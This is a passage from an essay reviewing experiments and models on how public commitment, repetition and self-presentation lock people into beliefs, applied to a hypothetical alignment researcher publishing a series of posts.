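Two groups of critics argued that the study had not given dissonance theory a fair test. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the second group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too might have felt dissonance and changed their opinions for the same reason as the first group. The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that a short task before the essay, the length of the essays or the pandemic might have weakened the effect.

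In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data using how free students reported feeling instead of which group they were in. Students who had argued for the increase became more favourable to it only if they reported a lot of freedom. Pauer and colleagues took this as support for the original theory.

Several members of the replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They agreed that their second group had felt freer than the equivalent groups in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. In the reanalysis, nobody had assigned students to feel free. A student who passionately opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in their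 favour and also be harder to persuade, which would produce the same correlation. The reanalysis also found that feeling free went with less attitude change among students who wrote about other subjects, which the theory doesn't explain.

The reply is most persuasive on the quality of the older evidence. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the same kind of essay, and the median number of people per group was 13.5. A study needs about 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the 104 had that many, and none had registered its methods in advance. A large literature of such studies can easily consist of chance findings. And if a few minutes of some other task remove the effect, as the critics suggest, it would rarely occur outside a laboratory, where people are nearly always busy with other tasks.

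The Harmon-Joneses are still right that the experiment can't show that coercion makes no difference, because it compared people who felt fairly free with people who felt very free. That limitation matters for prisoners of war, but much less for Ruth. Alignment researchers, like the participants, range from fairly free to very free. One may owe a funder a report on a particular subject, while another writes whatever she likes in the evenings. On this evidence, we shouldn't expect the second to become more attached to her conclusions just because she had more choice about writing them.

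The students also argued against their own views, whereas Ruth believes what she writes. She has no such conflict to resolve, so dissonance should matter to her mainly later, when the contrary result arrives, though the experiment did not test that.

### Which property has the best support

Active commitment has the best evidence of the four. It made volunteers more emphatic in Cioffi and Garner's experiments, increased blood donation in the field, and made students slower to abandon an estimate that nobody else had seen. The 2024 result for writing is consistent with this, but it can't separate the effect of taking a position from that of the thinking that goes into an argument. The claim that publicity matters is plausible but rests largely on one old experiment about lines. The experiments on effort measured something rather different from what Cialdini wants to explain. Free choice, which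 he ranks above the other three combined, had no effect on opinions in the only large and carefully controlled test described here, although threats and payments do seem to weaken later behaviour.

None of these experiments varies all four properties together, so none can support Cialdini's ranking. The 2024 study comes closest to testing part of it. Students in both groups spent the same few minutes writing arguments for the committee, but one group had more choice about doing so. That group also agreed aloud and signed a form, which should have committed them even more strongly, yet the two groups' opinions came out the same.

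A full test would need 16 groups, one for every combination of active or passive, public or private, easy or laborious, and free or required. If the effects simply add up, about 460 people in total would give an 80% chance of detecting any single property whose effect was as large as that of writing in the 2024 study. Showing that free choice outweighs the other three together by the same amount would take about 1,900 people, fewer than half the number that Vaidis and colleagues recruited.

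## How repeated public statements change the speaker's own opinion

The students in the tuition-fee study wrote one time and argued against their own views. In the experiments closest to Ruth's case, people state their own opinions, often several times, and researchers then measure whether those opinions have changed.

Ruth could become surer of her premise without learning anything new, or she could give less weight to the next result. Only the second is lock-in, but the first would also leave her too confident after a contrary result, even if she weighed that result correctly.

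### Saying the same thing several times

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, gave 150 students questionnaires on 15 political issues, such as capital punishment and offshore oil drilling. The students gave their opinion zero, one, three or five times, depending on the issue. They then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support". The researchers measured how far each rating was from the midpoint, so a rating at either end scored 14.

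Half of the students gave their earlier answers by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad". The more often they had answered about an issue, the more extreme their final rating was. The other half gave their earlier answers on nine-point scales, and repetition made no difference to their final ratings. Downing and colleagues suggest that these students remembered roughly which number they had given and stayed near it. This result is tentative because the difference between the two halves was not quite statistically significant.

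Making students choose between two words could itself have produced the effect, because those with no opinion had to pick a side and may then have stuck to it. So in the next experiment, 61 students said aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and were told it was fine not to feel much either way.

| Times the student had stated a view aloud | Average distance of the final rating from the midpoint (0 to 14) |
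| --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

Five statements moved the average by 1.1 points, or about 8% of the possible range. Unlike most experiments on requests, this one varied the number of steps, and the effect grew with repetition. A single statement had no visible effect, and most of the increase came between the third and the fifth. With so few students, the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

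The students' spoken statements also seemed to become slightly more extreme and less detailed with repetition, although neither trend quite reached significance. Downing and colleagues think that people drop their qualifications with practice and then rate their opinion to match the simpler version. This could easily happen to Ruth, whose first post says that honesty carried over to slightly harder questions in one model. By the sixth post, she may be writing only that honesty carries over.

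Pressure to be consistent may not explain this effect. In a third experiment, 55 students saw Chinese characters in shades between red and blue and named the colour each time. Later they saw the characters in black and had to recall the colours. Their answers were more extreme for characters they had seen more often, although presumably nobody felt committed to a character being red. The researchers take this as a sign that practising a label can be enough to make later judgements more extreme. But the students may also have remembered those colours better, since people who have forgotten a colour tend to guess something in the middle. The researchers also warn against taking the comparison with opinions too far.

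A more extreme rating may not mean a more extreme opinion, either. In *Real or Artifact?*, a thesis on the repetition effect, Norris (2011) considers whether people might find the rating scale ambiguous and choose a higher number because they feel more confident. That would be a problem for a study of how strongly people support a policy. It matters less for Ruth, because her premise is either true or false and we would worry about her becoming more confident in it without good reason.

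The students gave their final ratings in the same session, and Downing and colleagues suspected the effect would fade. Ruth's posts are weeks apart, so any such effect has time to wear off, though she also rereads and cites them.

### When other people repeat the argument

When people who already agree discuss an issue, their opinions tend to become more extreme, a pattern called group polarization. The usual explanations are that they hear new arguments and discover how many others share their view. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) tested whether stating one's own view also contributes.

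Researchers formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs and took turns speaking for 30 seconds, on a schedule that kept how often they spoke about an issue almost unrelated to how often they heard about it. Each extra statement made the speaker's final rating 0.09 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 14. Hearing about the issue one more time had no reliable effect. Hearing about it from one more person added 0.21 points, which was just short of statistical significance.

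At that rate, six statements would add only about half a point. The effect was larger in a second experiment, where 44 groups of three had a more natural discussion and each statement added 0.29 points. But here the researchers counted how often students spoke instead of controlling it, so some may have spoken more because they were becoming more convinced.

In recordings from the first experiment, speaking seemed to have the most effect in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. So in the second experiment, the researchers privately told one member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. Each statement added 0.44 points in the groups with a repeater and 0.14 in the others. The difference was significant only when the researchers excluded one group, whose members said at least 30 times in 16 minutes that they knew nothing about an issue. The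 reason for excluding it is sensible, but they decided after seeing the group's result.

Brauer and colleagues think that when people hear someone else use their argument, they feel validated and conclude that it must be a good one. Ruth could make this mistake with her collaborators. If one of them restates the case for the carry-over, she has some new evidence if he checked it independently, but none if he is only repeating her third post.

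### Publishing on a blog or writing in private

In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) compared public with private writing by asking 76 students to answer four questions about their lives. Some had to present themselves as extraverts and others as introverts, using real experiences that fitted the part. Half of each group posted their answers on a blog. The other half saved them in a document and were told that a single graduate student would analyse it later. All the students then privately rated how extraverted they really were.

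On the blog, students who had written as extraverts rated themselves 1.3 points higher than those who had written as introverts, on a scale from 1 to 11. In the private documents, the difference went the other way, by 0.9 points, though it could have been due to chance. The bloggers also used more words that express certainty, such as "always" and "absolutely" (1.6% of their words, compared with 1.2% in the private documents), but this did not explain the change in how they saw themselves.

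One reason for caution is that about 40% of the overall contrast between public and private writing comes from the reversal in the private documents, which the theory does not predict. The bloggers also had to give their name, age, hometown and dormitory, while the others were anonymous. Gonzales and Hancock acknowledge that the effect could therefore come from attaching a name to the writing instead of from having an audience.

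Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, repeated the experiment with 212 students and did not ask the bloggers to identify themselves. They also gave half of the students feedback confirming the part they had played. Bloggers received it from a supposed graduate student, and students who wrote in private received it from a fake personality-analysis program. The table shows how much more extraverted students rated themselves if they had written as extraverts rather than as introverts.

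| Experiment | Public blog | Private writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gonzales and Hancock, no feedback | 1.34 | −0.93 |
| Walther and colleagues, no feedback | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Walther and colleagues, confirming feedback | 0.95 | 1.20 |

Without feedback, writing on the blog had almost no effect, and the difference was larger in private than on the blog. The 2011 experiment therefore did not reproduce the main 2008 finding. Asking for names may have mattered after all, or the 2008 result may have been a fluke.

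Walther and colleagues conclude that publicity, feedback and self-presentation work together, but their main test can't establish this. It would also give a positive result if students came to resemble the part they had played, whatever the setting. In the table, feedback appears to matter more than publicity, but this is uncertain too. Feedback increased the average difference by 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.6, calculated from the published averages.

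The remaining finding is that people who describe themselves in a certain way then see themselves as slightly more like that, at least for a few minutes; neither experiment checked again later. *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a restatement co-written by Gonzales and Hancock, describes the process as a result of intentional self-presentation. So the theory applies more directly to Ruth's view of herself as the researcher who works on honesty than to her belief that honesty carries over. The two may be connected, but these experiments measured only self-image.

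### Looking for evidence one item at a time

Ruth's opinion also depends on what she reads. In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (2001), Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied how people choose evidence after taking a provisional position. They asked students in Munich whether German health insurance should cover alternative medicine. After making a preliminary decision, the students could read up to 16 one-page articles by experts. A two-sentence summary of each article showed which side it supported, and half of the articles opposed the student's decision.

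In the first experiment, 18 students saw all 16 summaries in a list, marked the articles they wanted, and then read them. Another 18 saw the summaries in pairs, one from each side, and read whatever they chose before seeing the next pair. The second experiment, with 60 students, compared the full list with summaries shown one at a time.

| How the students saw the summaries | Supporting articles chosen | Conflicting articles chosen |
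| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, full list | 3.17 | 2.39 |
| First experiment, in pairs | 5.28 | 2.94 |
| Second experiment, full list | 3.37 | 2.33 |
| Second experiment, one at a time | 5.57 | 2.80 |

Both groups preferred supporting articles on average, but the preference was much stronger among students who saw the summaries a few at a time. They chose at least as many conflicting articles as the students with the list, but many more supporting ones, so conflicting articles made up a smaller share of their choices (about 33%, compared with 41% for the list group in the second experiment).

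Students who saw the summaries gradually had no overview of them, and in the first experiment they also read each article before making their next choice. Either feature could explain the difference. To separate the two, the second experiment had some students with the full list read each article as they chose it, and some students without the list read everything at the end. Only the way the summaries appeared made a significant difference.

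The researchers considered two possible explanations. A person with a list can compare the articles and see whether her selection is lopsided. A person who sees one summary at a time has little to compare it with except her own decision, so she keeps returning to that decision and feels more committed to it. Two further experiments supported the second explanation. Three of the four researchers found the difference again in *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe* (2001) and ruled out an alternative explanation.

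The choice of topic was a weakness, because nearly all of the students wanted insurance to cover alternative medicine. In the second experiment, the four who disagreed chose on average 3.5 more articles that conflicted with their view than articles that supported it, so they too preferred the articles favourable to alternative medicine. Perhaps those articles were more interesting. If so, showing the summaries one at a time might have encouraged students to read more articles, most of them from the favourable side. Four people are too few to settle this, but a topic that divided the students evenly would have been a better test.

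However, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people did not search one-sidedly. Their existing preferences affected how they judged information but not which information they selected.

Ruth gets alignment papers a few at a time over many months, so her reading is closer to the condition with the stronger bias. But Jonas and colleagues found no consistent change in the bias over the course of either experiment, and Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), in *The process of selective exposure*, found that one-sided search weakens over time. These findings count against the idea that each new post makes her search more one-sided.

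These experiments measured what people chose to read and didn't test whether their beliefs changed. The students had no expertise and received a chocolate bar for taking part in the first experiment. Expertise may not help much, though. Jonas and colleagues cite an earlier study of an investment decision in which groups of managers from banks and industrial companies favoured supporting information at least as strongly as groups of students did. If the effect of the list is real, Ruth could reduce the bias by collecting the titles of new papers for a few months and choosing among them all at once.

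### Writing down a first opinion

An author who has stated an opinion may fail to use what she learns afterward, even if she reads both sides. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some people to write down an initial estimate before they received further information. Their final beliefs were substantially less accurate than those of people who had not written one down. Falk and Zimmermann conclude that committing to a first opinion leads people to neglect new and challenging information.

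This experiment is closer to lock-in than the others in this group, because its outcome depends on how people use new information after making a statement. It also measured accuracy, which is more informative than a change in a rating. Ruth may be right to become more confident, but a statement that makes people's final estimates worse has clearly done some harm.

Suppose someone makes an estimate and then receives a second one that is independent and equally reliable. Averaging the two reduces her typical error by about 29%. Giving the new estimate only 30% of the weight still reduces it by 24%. She loses most of the benefit only if she nearly ignores the new estimate. Giving it 10% of the weight, for example, reduces her error by 9%. A substantial loss of accuracy therefore suggests either that someone nearly ignored the new information or that it was much better than their first guess.

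Falk and Zimmermann attribute the effect to an internal desire to act consistently. Their explanation fits Deutsch and Gerard's result with the erasable pads, and is another reason to doubt that keeping a draft private would fully protect Ruth.

Other work by Falk and Zimmermann suggests that an audience adds to the pressure to be consistent. In their working paper *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), they proposed that people act consistently to signal personal and intellectual strength. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), they found experimentally that consistency is associated with skill, that other people value it, and that this leads people to act consistently. Readers may therefore be partly right to think less of an author who reverses herself, since someone whose first opinions are good seldom has to change them much. But an author who knows this can look skilled by refusing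 to change her mind.

The experiment compared writing down a first estimate with not writing one down, so it doesn't show whether Ruth's eighth post would add anything to the effect of her first. An estimate made for an experiment also takes little work, and people know when they make it that more information is coming. Ruth's posts take weeks, and when she wrote the third she didn't know that anyone would test a much larger model.

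The results on repetition and on first estimates also suggest different advice about stating probabilities. Students who gave numerical ratings did not become more extreme with repetition, so putting a probability on her premise in every post might keep Ruth from talking herself into greater confidence. But writing down a first estimate made people worse at using later information, so stating a probability might also keep her from lowering it when she should. Both could be true, since remembering a number may keep an opinion from moving in either direction. Committing in advance to make a new estimate after each important result might help, but neither experiment tested that.

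## Comparing a series of posts with a series of requests

*Cached Selves*, which Salamon and Rayhawk posted on LessWrong in 2009, applies research on commitment to what people say as well as to the favours they do. People build a picture of themselves from what they remember saying and doing. Someone who says something without obvious outside pressure is therefore liable to believe it afterwards, even if she said it only to please a friend. A manager who praises rule-following because she wants her staff to follow her rules may come to believe in rules generally. The example closest to Ruth is a person who works for a cause and chooses her words to attract donors and collaborators. Her beliefs may drift towards what they want to hear.

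The evidence in the essay includes Freedman's toy-robot experiment, the 1966 lawn-sign study, and a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious task had been interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely to say later that the task had interested them, while those paid $20 still thought it was boring. None of these studies followed anyone through a series of statements or tested how people responded to contrary evidence. The essay also probably overstates the effect. According to the essay, almost any unforced remark can "hijack" a person's self-concept for a long time, but in the 2024 tuition-fee study, writing arguments for an unwelcome policy changed opinion only slightly.

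Salamon and Rayhawk suggested five kinds of remedy:

- Reduce the outside pressure on what you say, for instance through anonymity, tenure or independent wealth, or by warning people that you often change your mind.
- Say only what you wouldn't mind being consistent with, which usually means claiming no more than the evidence supports.
- Change what counts as consistent. Someone who has just adopted an opinion can think of herself as a person who responds to arguments, instead of as a supporter of that opinion. She can also imagine that she inherited her life from somebody else, and "ignore sunk words" as she would ignore sunk costs.
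- List the strongest consistency pressures on your beliefs and compensate for them, perhaps by writing critiques of your own views.
- Go back to the raw data more often, and take an equally sensible friend's opinion as seriously as the one you held ten minutes ago.

Salamon and Rayhawk offered these as possibilities and did not recommend them. Another possibility was to become comfortable with lying, so that one would feel no need to believe one's own false statements. Commenters pointed out that this conflicts with strict honesty. Salamon agreed that nobody could fully practise both, and asked for evidence on any of the remedies, even anecdotes. One reader had argued for doubtful views from throwaway accounts and found this especially useful for attracting good criticism. Another deliberately used the same name everywhere, so that other people's expectations would enforce good behaviour.

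Dozens of later LessWrong posts and comments link to the essay, most of them from before 2014. In 2021 its authors added a note doubting the research on priming, the claim that a passing word or image can change someone's judgement for the next few minutes. They believed most priming studies had failed to replicate, though they had not looked into it in depth. They still used many of the remedies and found them helpful, but told readers not to adopt them because of the studies. The essay had mentioned priming mainly as a comparison, so the note does not settle how well the commitment studies have held up.

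Claiming no more than the evidence supports and returning to the raw data would be good practice for Ruth even if consistency pressure turned out to be weak. Anonymity would have a bigger downside for her, because she needs collaborators and funders to know who she is.

### The two cases side by side

The last column of this table shows how each difference should affect lock-in among authors, compared with what the experiments on requests would suggest.

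| | Sequence of requests | Series of posts | Lock-in among authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asks | An experimenter, fundraiser or seller | Usually nobody | Unclear: the author owes nobody the next step, but can't credit anyone else with the last one |
| Who chooses the next step | The requester | The author | Less, because she can stop or change direction |
| Who knows the end | Only the requester | The author if she planned it, otherwise nobody | More if she has announced a conclusion, less if she has announced only a question |
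| Whether the next step continues the same task | Sometimes | Nearly always | More persistence, but not clearly more lock-in |
| Publicity | One or two people usually see the favour | Anyone can read the posts, under her name, for years | Probably more |
| Effort | Usually minutes | Weeks for each post | Probably more |
| Reward | Little or none | Reputation, grants and jobs | Less through self-perception, more if she would lose the rewards by changing her mind |
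| Labels from other people | Experimenters sometimes call the person helpful | Readers know her by her agenda | More |
| Evidence between steps | Almost none | Experiments, papers and criticism | Less, provided that earlier posts don't make her discount it |

Nobody has measured most of these effects in authors, so counting the rows on each side wouldn't settle the question. The most important difference is in the last row. A homeowner who accepts a small road-safety sign learns nothing in the next two weeks that might show accepting it was a mistake, so the experiment can't test whether she would have ignored such information.

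### The case for the analogy

Ruth's position combines several conditions that seem to strengthen commitment. Each post continues a task she has already begun, takes weeks of work, and appears under her name. Readers also know her as the researcher who works on honesty. Such labels strengthened the foot-in-the-door effect in Burger's pooled experiments, and Ruth hears hers far more often than those participants heard theirs. But experimenters have rarely combined these conditions, so we don't know whether their effects add up.

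Ruth's posts also depend on one another logically, unlike favours. A person can agree to display a small sign and refuse a large one without contradicting himself. If Ruth abandons the claim in her third post but leaves the last three unchanged, she contradicts herself, and any careful reader could notice.

The lack of a requester may not protect her much, because people can feel bound by judgements that nobody talked them into. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, showed 30 people a sequence of twelve discs in different positions and asked them to estimate the centre of the source. After the sixth disc, the participants either judged whether the source lay to the left or the right, or saw a cue that was correct 75% of the time. Discs that agreed with a participant's own judgement then affected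 the final estimate more than discs that contradicted it. The cue had a similar but weaker effect. Yet in the closely balanced trials that the researchers analysed, the participants' own judgements were right only 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the cue.

Brain recordings showed that the participants' visual system registered the contradictory discs precisely, although these discs influenced their answers less. Park and colleagues conclude that people might be able to correct the bias deliberately, since the information is not lost. The bias was clearest for the discs immediately after the judgement, so it may not last for weeks.

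An earlier experiment comes closer to measuring lock-in. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed data from a task in which 20 people saw eight numbers, then eight more, and estimated the average of all sixteen. Halfway through, they either said whether the average so far was above or below 50, or pressed the space bar. Those who had stated a judgement gave the later numbers less weight. Ten people who judged the direction of moving dots showed the same pattern.

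Stating a judgement between the two halves of the evidence did not make people's final estimates noticeably worse. They relied too much on the earlier evidence after stating a judgement, and too much on the later evidence after only pressing a key. The total weight they gave to the two halves hardly changed. The experiment supports the idea that stating a judgement makes people less responsive to what follows, but not that this always harms accuracy. It also tested only one judgement per trial, so it can't show whether a second or third would reduce the weight given to later evidence further.

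Concern for reputation could further reduce an author's response to new findings. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates what he has just learned, because a bold move suggests that he has good information. Later he becomes unwilling to change his investments, because a large change would suggest that his earlier decisions were wrong. An author with the same motive would overstate her early findings and then respond less and less to new ones, even if writing did not affect how she saw herself.

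### The case against it

Ruth takes each step for a reason. Signing a petition teaches people almost nothing about road safety, but she wrote her fourth post after running experiments and thinking about the results. A good research programme also moves from modest claims to ambitious ones, so the fact that she ended up far from where she began is no evidence that small commitments led her there.

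Ruth also has readers who can attack her third post before she writes the fourth. A fundraiser who plans a large request has every reason to keep quiet about it, and usually nobody else is present to object. If Ruth had spent the same year on one long paper, she might have done as much work and grown as attached to her conclusion without hearing any objections until the end. Publishing in instalments could therefore cause less lock-in than writing a long paper, even if it causes more than writing nothing. This advantage depends on competent critics responding early, which they often don't.

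An author also doesn't always gain by repeating herself. Readers of a research forum want something new, and an unexpected reversal may interest them more than another defence of the same premise. *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) shows that changing one's mind can be a sign of ability. In its model, a consultant gives a client an early report and then a final one based on better information. If talented consultants also improve faster than mediocre ones, a talented consultant trusts the new information enough to reverse himself, while a mediocre one is more inclined to repeat his first report, hoping it proves right, because clients pay most for someone who was right both times.

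Falk and Zimmermann reached the opposite conclusion about what consistency signals, because they assumed that strong people know the right answer from the beginning. Li's assumption fits research better, since nobody knows at the start whether honesty will carry over. But readers who admire certainty may judge Ruth as Falk and Zimmermann's model predicts. Li also assumes that the truth comes out soon enough to affect the consultant's next fee. Ruth's premise concerns questions that no human can check, so her audience may judge her for years without knowing whether she was right.

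Li then asks whether the client should request both reports or only the final one. With only a final report, the consultant has no earlier statement to defend, but the client never learns the consultant's first impression. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't help, because the consultant will give his latest opinion twice. A single report is better for a client who mainly needs to know which answer is more likely, while two reports can be better if the decision depends on exactly how likely it is. By the same reasoning, a series may give Ruth's readers useful information about how her view developed, even if she is too loyal to her earlier posts in some of the later ones.

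These objections weaken the comparison with requests, because an author can have good reasons to keep going, but they don't rule out lock-in. Experiments and criticism can correct Ruth only if she weighs them properly, and her earlier posts may have affected how she weighs them.

### Separating lock-in from justified confidence

One commenter on *Cached Selves* asked how people can tell whether a new influence is hijacking them or rescuing them from an earlier hijacking. When probabilities are stated, people can work out part of the answer with arithmetic.

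As before, if a result is four times as likely when Ruth's premise is false as when it is true, it should divide her odds by four. That lowers her confidence in the premise from 80% to 50%, or from 95% to about 83%. Both are the same shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

The weight an author gives a result is her actual shift in log-odds divided by the shift the evidence justifies. If the evidence justifies dividing the odds by four and she only halves them, she has given the result half its weight, because dividing by four is the same as halving twice.

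| Weight given to the result | Starting at 80% | Starting at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 50% | 83% |
| Three quarters | 59% | 87% |
| Half | 67% | 90% |
| One quarter | 74% | 93% |
| None | 80% | 95% |

If posts produce lock-in step by step, the weight an author gives to contrary evidence should fall as posts accumulate. Ruth might give a contrary result its full weight after one post, three quarters after four, and half after eight. If her growing confidence were justified, she would start from a higher probability but still give the result its full weight. An author who gives contrary results half weight needs two of them to reach the belief that one should have produced, which could mean another year on the wrong programme.

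It is hard to decide how strong the evidence is. Ruth may believe that the other group tested the large model badly, so that the result is only twice as likely if her premise is false as if it is true. She should then drop from 80% to 67%, and an observer who thinks the test was sound will wrongly accuse her of lock-in. She could guard against this by writing down, before the result arrives, how much a failure would count against her premise. If she writes that a failure would be four times as likely if the premise is false, but later treats it as only twice as likely, she should have to name the flaw she found in the test.

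It would also help to compare how she treats good and bad news. Suppose she receives one favourable and one unfavourable result of equal strength. They should cancel out and leave her at 80%. If she gives the favourable result full weight and the unfavourable one only half, she ends at 89%, and after three such pairs she reaches 97%. She would be almost certain after seeing balanced evidence, and she could truthfully say that she had considered every result.

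### A model in which past choices shift belief

Yang's *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (2025) describes mathematically how a past choice could affect present beliefs. In the model, a person makes a choice, adjusts her beliefs, then chooses again. When she adjusts her beliefs, she wants to believe whatever makes her first choice look good, but she also dislikes moving far from what she honestly thinks. A number called the dissonance factor measures how strongly she wants to justify herself, and when it is zero she is fully rational.

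In a simple case with two possibilities and a fixed next choice, the result is:

*distorted log-odds = honest log-odds + dissonance factor × stake*

The stake is how much better a person's choices turn out if the premise is true than if it is false. For Ruth, it might include the value of eight posts and a grant application. Yang's model has only two periods, but if every post raised the stake, the distortion would grow throughout a series.

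This distortion is different from giving evidence too little weight, because it adds the same amount to her log-odds however strong the evidence is. Suppose it doubles her odds. Starting from an honest 80%, these are her beliefs after contrary results of different strengths:

| How much likelier the result is if the premise is false | Unbiased | Half weight | Yang's distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
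| 4 times | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 16 times | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 times | 4% | 29% | 7% |

Only a very strong result can distinguish the two biases, because it nearly overwhelms Yang's distortion but leaves someone who uses half weight far too confident. If Ruth mainly suffers from Yang's distortion, one decisive experiment would help her more than several suggestive ones. If the distortion had already doubled her odds before the result arrived, she would still divide them by four, so it would not count as lock-in.

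Yang's model also supports one of Salamon and Rayhawk's remedies. In one application, people have paid for an old technology and then receive evidence about a better one. Those with lower incomes are less likely to switch, because a wasted investment hurts them more, which gives them a stronger motive to believe it was worthwhile. A researcher whose whole reputation depends on one agenda is in a similar position. Tenure, or a second line of work, would give her less to lose.

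The same reasoning explains why effort could strengthen belief and payment could weaken it. However, Yang designed the model to reproduce such findings, so its agreement with them is not further evidence for them. An extension of the model also implies that people justify choices more when they made them freely. That effect did not appear in the 2024 replication, which compared students who had more and less choice, and Yang acknowledges the result as a challenge.

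### When belief changes before the posts do

Even if Ruth gives the contrary result its full weight, her posts may not show it for months. One reason is that withdrawing a premise means repairing the later posts that rely on it. After her fifth post, she could have withdrawn the third with a short note, because nothing she had published depended heavily on it. After the eighth, she would also have to repair three more posts. If each takes three days, the repairs would take nine working days.

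To an outside observer, this looks much like lock-in, because in both cases an author takes longer to correct herself the more she has published. The two should differ in how quickly she changes things that require no rewriting, such as her next experiment, her advice to collaborators or the odds at which she would bet. If those change within a week but the posts don't, the work of repairing the posts is probably delaying her. Another test is to make corrections easier. If a single sentence would do and she still publishes no correction, she must have some other reason.

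Some delay is sensible. Suppose the result has taken Ruth to 50% and another group will report a better test in two months. If she rewrites everything now, there may be an even chance that she will have to change it back. That is a reason to postpone the rewrite, but not a warning at the top of the third post, which would take her ten minutes and would stop readers from relying on the post in the meantime. Salamon and Rayhawk's 2021 note is a warning of this kind, a few lines long, with the original argument still below it.

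Reputation can delay a revision too. The economists Halac and Kremer point out that a manager who learns privately that a project is failing may put off quitting if admitting failure would damage his reputation. Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 model shows how far apart public statements and private beliefs could get. In the model, some people know the right answer and others only receive hints, and an audience takes any reversal as proof that someone belongs to the second group. A person whose second hint contradicts her first will stand by her original answer in public if

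*α × β ≥ 1 − 2p*

Here α is the share of people who know the answer, β is how much she values seeming to be one of them, relative to a value of 1 for being right, and *p* is the probability she now gives her original answer. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the left side is 0.4, so she will defend her original answer if she gives it at least a 30% chance of being right. At 30%, an author would repeat her claim even though she knew it was probably wrong.

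The time needed for rewriting could also cause lock-in. Ruth has to spend those nine days only if the premise is false, so they add to her stake in its being true. In Yang's model, a larger stake strengthens her belief in the premise. She might put off the repairs at first and later decide that the third post didn't need any.

### Readers who agree one step at a time

A series can also mislead readers who feel no pressure to be consistent. Suppose an argument takes ten posts, one step per post, and each step is 95% likely to be right if the earlier ones are. A reader may reasonably accept each post as she reads it, but the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If she treats each accepted post as settled before starting the next, she will finish about 95% confident in the conclusion, when the argument justifies only about 60% confidence.

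The conclusion may still be true for other reasons, so 60% is the support this argument provides, not necessarily the probability she should end up with. For the argument to provide 90% support, each of the ten steps would have to be about 99% likely. One weak step also lowers the support a lot. If nine steps are 95% likely and the other is only 70% likely, the support falls to 44%.

One commenter on *Cached Selves* recommended a "thought quarantine" for persuasive writing: waiting a day or two and considering counter-arguments before adopting an idea. After finishing a series, the reader would also need to go back to the first post, because a doubt that seemed too small to matter there applies to every later post.

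## Analysts, forecasters and scientists who revise in public

Ruth may wait years to find out whether her premise is true. Stock analysts and tournament forecasters also publish one judgement after another, but they usually learn within months whether each was right. Researchers can therefore check whether these analysts and forecasters respond to bad news as much as they should.

### Stock analysts after a wrong forecast

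Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and predict companies' earnings for investors. They publish earnings-per-share forecasts for the next quarter and the whole year, and usually revise the yearly figure after each quarterly report. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) studied analysts who had disagreed with their colleagues and turned out to be wrong.

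Suppose the median forecast for a company's first quarter is $1.00 a share, one analyst predicts $1.10, and the company reports $0.90. She departed from the median in the wrong direction and missed by more than her colleagues did, so we would expect her to revise her yearly forecast by more. It is more interesting to compare her with an analyst in another case who missed by the same amount with a forecast at the median.

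The data covered 6,202 analysts and 3,513 companies from 1990 to early 2008, and included 130,499 pairs of yearly forecasts, one made before a quarterly report and one after. Beshears and Milkman controlled for the size of each analyst's miss and compared each analyst with herself on the same company in other quarters. The result therefore can't come simply from stubborn people making unusual forecasts more often. That kind of self-selection makes it hard to compare writers of long series with writers of short ones.

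On a $100 share, analysts at the median changed their yearly forecast by 5.7 cents in response to each extra 10 cents of surprise. Analysts who had been one standard deviation out of line in the wrong direction changed theirs by 3.8 cents, about a third less.

However, in the same regression, out-of-line analysts also make an extra revision of about 3.3 cents whatever the size of the surprise, perhaps because analysts with unusual forecasts tend to drift back towards their colleagues anyway. With both effects combined, an out-of-line analyst would revise by about 6 cents less than a colleague after a 50-cent surprise, but by about 2 cents more after a surprise of 7 cents, roughly the median. The two revisions are equal when the surprise is about 17 cents. So the stubbornness is mainly a failure to respond enough to large surprises, which matter most for Ruth because her bad news is a clear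 failure in a much larger model.

Beshears and Milkman tested whether analysts who hold out against their colleagues know something the others don't. They calculated what the out-of-line analysts would have predicted if they had responded to surprises as strongly as the median analyst. These hypothetical forecasts were significantly more accurate than the real ones, so on average the analysts' confidence was not justified. The test is less decisive than it sounds, because earlier studies had found that analysts in general respond too little to earnings reports. Moving almost any analyst's forecast further in the direction of the news might therefore have improved it.

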